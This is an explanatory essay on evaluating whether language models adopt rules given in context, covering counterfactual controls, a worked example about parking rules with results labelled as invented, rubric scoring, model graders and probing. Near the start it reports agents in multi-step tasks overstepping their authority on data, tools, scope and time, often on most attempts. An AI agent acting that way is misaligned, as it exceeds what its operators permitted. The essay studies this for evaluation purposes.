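An agent may follow a policy at first and break it an hour later. Longer sessions will contain more violations even if the chance of a violation on each turn stays the same, just as longer programs gave models more chances to misread a swapped operator. To show that a model follows a rule less reliably as a session goes on, researchers have to find that the chance of a violation per turn rises.

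*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents overstep the limits of their authority on data, tools, scope and time in multi-step tasks. Each model attempted each task four times. Among the tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of a violation, the figure would have been about 53%, so agents seem to overstep on certain tasks almost every time. These figures don't establish that agents follow the limits less as a task goes on, because the violations could come early or late in each attempt.

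*Drift No More?* (2025) compares the word probabilities of smaller models with those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of τ-bench conversations, using GPT-4.1 as the reference for staying on goal. It also inserts reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. The tested models play the customer, so the study measures drift from the customer's goal and only indirectly shows how well an agent keeps to company policy.

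Some failures in the original τ-bench do look like forgetting. About a fifth of GPT-4o's failures in the shop tasks came from completing only part of a request, and in some of these the agent left out something the customer had asked for at the start. A company policy is less likely to be forgotten this way than a customer's request, because it is usually in the system message, which the harness keeps even if it drops early turns.

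An agent can also look up a rule again when it needs it. Choi and colleagues gave their agent a tool for retrieving policy notes, which it can use whenever the conversation changes subject, such as from baggage to a cancellation. This agent did only slightly worse than one with all the notes in its context from the start.

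## How to test whether a rule has been adopted

A customer-service agent can handle a refund correctly without using the refund policy in its prompt. In τ-bench's simulated shop, GPT-4o did almost as well when researchers removed the policy. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a rule until the experimenter has excluded other ways of reaching that answer. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

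Most of the remedies are counterfactual comparisons, in which the experimenter reruns the same items with one condition changed. The table lists seven controls, each with a case that used it or something close to it.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The same items under the default rule | The new rule caused the errors, when the items were hard anyway | Programs with ordinary operators |
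| The same items without any rule | The rule produced the right answers, when the model would have given them anyway | Customer service without the policy |
| Asking the model for the rule | The model couldn't apply the rule, when it had missed or misread it | Counting in base 9 |
| The rule's reverse | The model followed the text, when it just preferred one kind of answer | Flipped film-review labels |
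| Held-out combinations | The model applied the rule, when it copied an example | Made-up word endings |
| Questions about consequences | The model adopted the rule, when it could only repeat it | An embassy after the capital moves |
| A later return to the default | The model keeps track of which rule is in force, when it sticks with whichever one it picked up | Card sorting, where the rule keeps changing |

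Results with the new rule can be compared with results from a prompt that states the ordinary rule or from one that states no rule. If the prompt states the ordinary rule, the model has as much to read and apply as it does with the new one, so a difference in accuracy probably comes from the content of the rule. A prompt with no rule shows what the model would have answered anyway. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion to CL-bench based on group chats, personal notes and activity logs, includes a check of the second kind. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of the tasks with their contexts and 1.7% without them.

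The experimenter should ask the model to state the rule in a separate conversation, because stating it can change how well the model applies it afterwards. A model that can state the rule may still fail to apply it. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list a task's requirements before answering, the lists covered 83% of the rubrics that its final answers failed.

### A parking test

Suppose drivers may normally park beside an unmarked kerb but not beside a yellow line, and the fictional town of Aldermoor reverses this rule. Each test item describes three streets, and the model has to say where a driver can park. For example, Elm Street has a yellow line, Oak Street has no line, and Ash Street is closed for roadworks. Oak Street is the correct answer under the ordinary rule and Elm Street is correct under Aldermoor's, while Ash Street is wrong under both.

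The closed street lets a tester distinguish a return to the default rule from other mistakes. If Elm and Oak were the only options, every wrong answer under the new rule would also be the default answer, so the two kinds of error would look the same.

The experimenter writes 100 scenes like this, with different street names in different orders, and runs each with three prompts. One states the ordinary rule, one states Aldermoor's rule, and one states no rule. The counts in the table are invented.

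| Invented results for 100 scenes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule: correct | 98 | 82 |
| No rule: answers that happen to fit the new rule | 1 | 2 |
| New rule: correct | 80 | 80 |
| New rule: default-rule errors | 18 | 3 |
| New rule: chose the closed street | 2 | 17 |

Both models got 80 scenes right under the new rule. They almost never chose the yellow line when the prompt had no rule, so the notice must have changed their answers. Model A made 18 default-rule errors, while Model B made only three. Most of Model B's errors sent drivers to the closed street, and its score of 82 under the ordinary rule suggests that it has trouble with these scenes whatever the rule is. A reminder about Aldermoor's yellow lines might help Model A but would do little for Model B.

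Some of Model A's 18 errors could be careless choices that happened to match the default, but its near-perfect score under the ordinary rule suggests that few are. The difference of 15 default-rule errors between the models is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same proportions in only 20 scenes, the difference would be about 1.6 times its standard error, which is inconclusive.

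The prompts for the ordinary rule and Aldermoor's new rule are also the reverse of each other. A model that chose the street with a line just because the notice mentions lines would score 100% under Aldermoor's rule and 0% under the ordinary one.

To test a held-out combination, the experimenter can add a sentence to the notice saying that the two kinds of kerb swap meanings on market days. Three worked examples follow:

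- Yellow line, normal day: parking allowed
- No line, normal day: parking forbidden
- Yellow line, market day: parking forbidden

The question is whether a driver can park beside an unmarked kerb on a market day. The correct answer is yes, but the answer is no in both the example with an unmarked kerb and the example with a market day. A model that copies the answer from either example will answer incorrectly.

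To test carry-over, the experimenter might ask whether Aldermoor's council should paint a line or remove one to create more parking on Mill Road. The correct answer is to paint one, although the question doesn't mention what lines mean. Asking the same question about a neighbouring town, where the correct answer is the opposite, would show whether the model applies the change too widely.

Finally, a new message announces that Aldermoor has gone back to the ordinary rule, and the experimenter runs the scenes again. If the model still sends drivers to the yellow line, it is following a rule that no longer applies. But a model that had stopped applying Aldermoor's rule for some reason other than the announcement would also pass this check. The experimenter therefore also needs to run the scenes with unrelated text of the same length in place of the announcement, so that the yellow line is still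 the right answer.

### How scoring changes the verdict

Each parking scene has one right answer, but a CL-bench task has 16.6 rubrics on average, and an answer has to pass all of them. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each rubric, independently of the others, its chance of solving a task with the average number of rubrics would be:

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

This is close to the best published score, 28.1%, which Zhong and colleagues' four-step method achieved with GPT-5.1. *Ask Before You Answer* still listed it as the best result in October 2026. A model could therefore meet more than nine out of ten requirements and still fail three quarters of the tasks.

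However, the results don't fit the assumption of independence. Without the four-step method, GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the rubrics in Zhong and colleagues' tests. If it passed each rubric independently at that rate, it would have about a 1% chance of solving an average task, but it solved 22.55% of the tasks. Its failures must be concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with none.

A model that fails one rubric in a task is more likely to fail others in the same task, partly because the rubrics often depend on each other. In one CL-bench task, the model receives an electron's positions over time and must work out the angle at which it entered a magnetic field. Separate rubrics cover the electron's speed in each direction, its combined speed across the field, and the angle. A mistake in one of the early speeds can make the model fail several rubrics. Some tasks are also harder than others.

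The number of rubrics per task also matters, because it varies and can be as high as 114. If half the tasks had five rubrics and the other half had about 28, the average would still be 16.6. But a model with an independent 92% chance of passing each rubric would solve 38% of the tasks, compared with 25% if every task had the average number. Differences in the number of rubrics therefore explain some of the gap between 1% and 22.55%, though probably not most of it.

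All-or-nothing scoring can also hide partial success. Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 found the correct angle for the electron, 27.0 degrees, but its answer failed because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give units for the positions. A refusal would have received the same score.

The share of tasks a model solves can depend heavily on how many rubrics an answer must pass. In *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 solved about 77% of the tasks when an answer had to pass 60% of its rubrics, and 19% when it had to pass them all. The ranking of the ten models stayed broadly the same, so the threshold mattered much more for judging whether models can do such tasks than for comparing them.

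The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. In one setup of the coding benchmark *SWE-Nexus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 (37.8% against 33.7%), but GPT-5.5 did better when partial solutions earned credit (59.7% against 51.3%). The newer GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap between complete and partial success on the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), with a pass rate of 28.7% and an average score of 66.8%.

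To measure rule adoption, an experimenter should score the rubrics that depend on the new rule separately from the rest. For example, the electron's angle would be scored separately from the units. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when one broken rule spoils the result, as it might in a tax return.

### When a language model does the grading

A simple program can check whether an answer names Elm Street. CL-bench answers are too long and varied for that, so GPT-5.1 grades them. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 graded answers and found that the grader's accuracy was above 90%, but didn't say whether this figure is for individual rubrics or whole answers.

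The difference matters because small errors add up. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied rubrics, at random, would fail about 15% of perfect answers graded on 16.6 rubrics. If it wrongly rejected 10%, it would fail about 83%.

Agreement between graders can look better than it is. For *CL-bench Life*, three language models graded the same answers, and each pair agreed on 93.0% to 94.5% of their verdicts. When most answers fail, two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

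κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three pairs of graders scored between 0.71 and 0.77. For the pair with 93.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.71, chance agreement is about 76%, which is what two graders would reach if each failed 86% of answers at random. The ten models in the main results failed 86.2% of tasks on average, so the agreement figures probably refer to whole answers. In that case, a grader that failed every answer without reading it would agree with either of the others about 86% of the time. The real graders agreed considerably more often than that, but the pair with 93% agreement still disagreed on 7% of answers, on a test where the best model scored 19.3%.

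A grader can also revert to the default rule. *CL-bench Life* gives its grader the answer and the rubrics but not the context, because the researchers found that including the context made the grader worse at following its instructions. Suppose a rubric in the parking test requires the answer to name "the street where parking is legal". Without Aldermoor's notice, a grader would probably accept Oak Street. A rubric that names Elm Street avoids this problem.

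Dou and colleagues told their grader to look for implicit requirements in the rubrics, such as language style and logical structure. A strict grader following these instructions might fail an answer for something that no rubric states.

### Guessing and memory

Random guessing would get a third of the parking scenes right, but simple strategies can do much better. For example, the model that always chose the street with a line scored well above a third under the new rule. Experimenters should therefore work out what such shortcuts would score before running a test, as Lepori and colleagues did for their word grids.

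A model can't have memorised the answers to a test set in an invented town, but its developers may still have trained it on similar tests. A model that has seen many puzzles with reversed rules might reverse its answer whenever a prompt mentions a local notice. The test should therefore include some notices that confirm the ordinary rule, since a model with this habit would get them wrong.

A published benchmark can also lose its value over time if its tasks end up in training data. CL-bench's licence allows people to use it only for evaluation, but that can't guarantee the tasks stay out. Running the tasks without their contexts, as Dou and colleagues did, can reveal memorised answers, but it may miss familiarity that helps only when the context is present, such as knowing which of its many rules matter. Newly generated towns and notices are a better safeguard.

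Test material can also leak through the prompt, without any training, and the sample lists in Zhong and colleagues' method may have leaked some. *Ask Before You Answer* rebuilt this method to test it on CL-bench Life and took the sample lists only from the original CL-bench.

### The same rule in other words

An experimenter can word Aldermoor's rule in many ways. One notice might say that yellow lines mark parking places. Another might say that drivers may stop beside marked kerbs but must keep away from unmarked ones. A model that has adopted the rule should give the same answers with either notice.

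Suppose that a model scores 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 35% with five wordings of a notice. (These figures are also invented.) Its average is 80%, the same as Model A's and Model B's, but most of its errors come from one wording, which only the separate results would show. QwQ-32B had a drop just as large when researchers rewrote the rules for swapped operators in a more detailed notation. That notation also required more steps, so wording doesn't account for all of the drop. A fair comparison needs notices that have the same content and take about the same amount of work to apply.

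Rewording a scene doesn't create an independent test. Twenty scenes with five wordings each make 100 prompts, but if the model always gives the same answer to all five wordings, there are only 20 independent results. The standard error of an 80% score would then be about 9 percentage points instead of 4.

Many tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, are variants of the same scenario, so their results aren't independent. To estimate the uncertainty in a score, *Argo-Bench* repeatedly draws random samples from the 146 underlying scenarios, keeping all the variants of a scenario together, and recalculates the score each time. It also compares models task by task, which reduces the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

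### What a model's internals can add

Model A may have made its 18 default-rule errors because it failed to register Aldermoor's notice, or because it registered the notice but didn't use it. The parking results can't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter with access to the model's activations can train a probe on other scenes to detect which rule is in force, then apply it to the 18 failures. If the probe detects Aldermoor's rule as clearly in the failures as in the scenes the model got right, the model probably registered the rule but failed to apply it.

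Next, the experimenter subtracts the average activations under the ordinary notice from those under Aldermoor's notice, then adds the difference to the activations in a run with the ordinary notice. If the model switches its answer from Oak Street to Elm Street, and a random change of the same size doesn't have this effect, the edited activations can influence the answer.

A successful probe is not enough without an edit that tests whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Beckmann and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the taxi model's activations. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.988 for intersections it had not been trained on. But it reached 0.534 on an untrained network of the same design, so a probe can find some structure that the network never learned. They didn't show that the model uses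 these coordinates to navigate. Their evidence that it uses its position came from separate edits.

Looking inside a model can reveal that a behavioural test measures the wrong thing, as Beckmann and colleagues showed for the compression score, which mostly tracked the difficulty of the ride. But internal measurements can also mislead. In the same study, the large random-walk model did at least as well as a smaller one on internal measurements but completed fewer rides with frequent adversarial detours. Probes could reliably read the position at more than 99% of intersections in both models, and edits to the position worked in most scenes for 94.0% of intersections in the larger model and 88.5% in the smaller one. The larger model completed only 63.1% of the rides, compared with 77.5% for the smaller model, which lost track of its position about a third as often.

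A model may have the rule even if a probe fails to find it, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read. Lepori and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may represent a structure in its written chain of thought instead of in the geometry of its activations. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so they have to rely on behavioural controls for those models.
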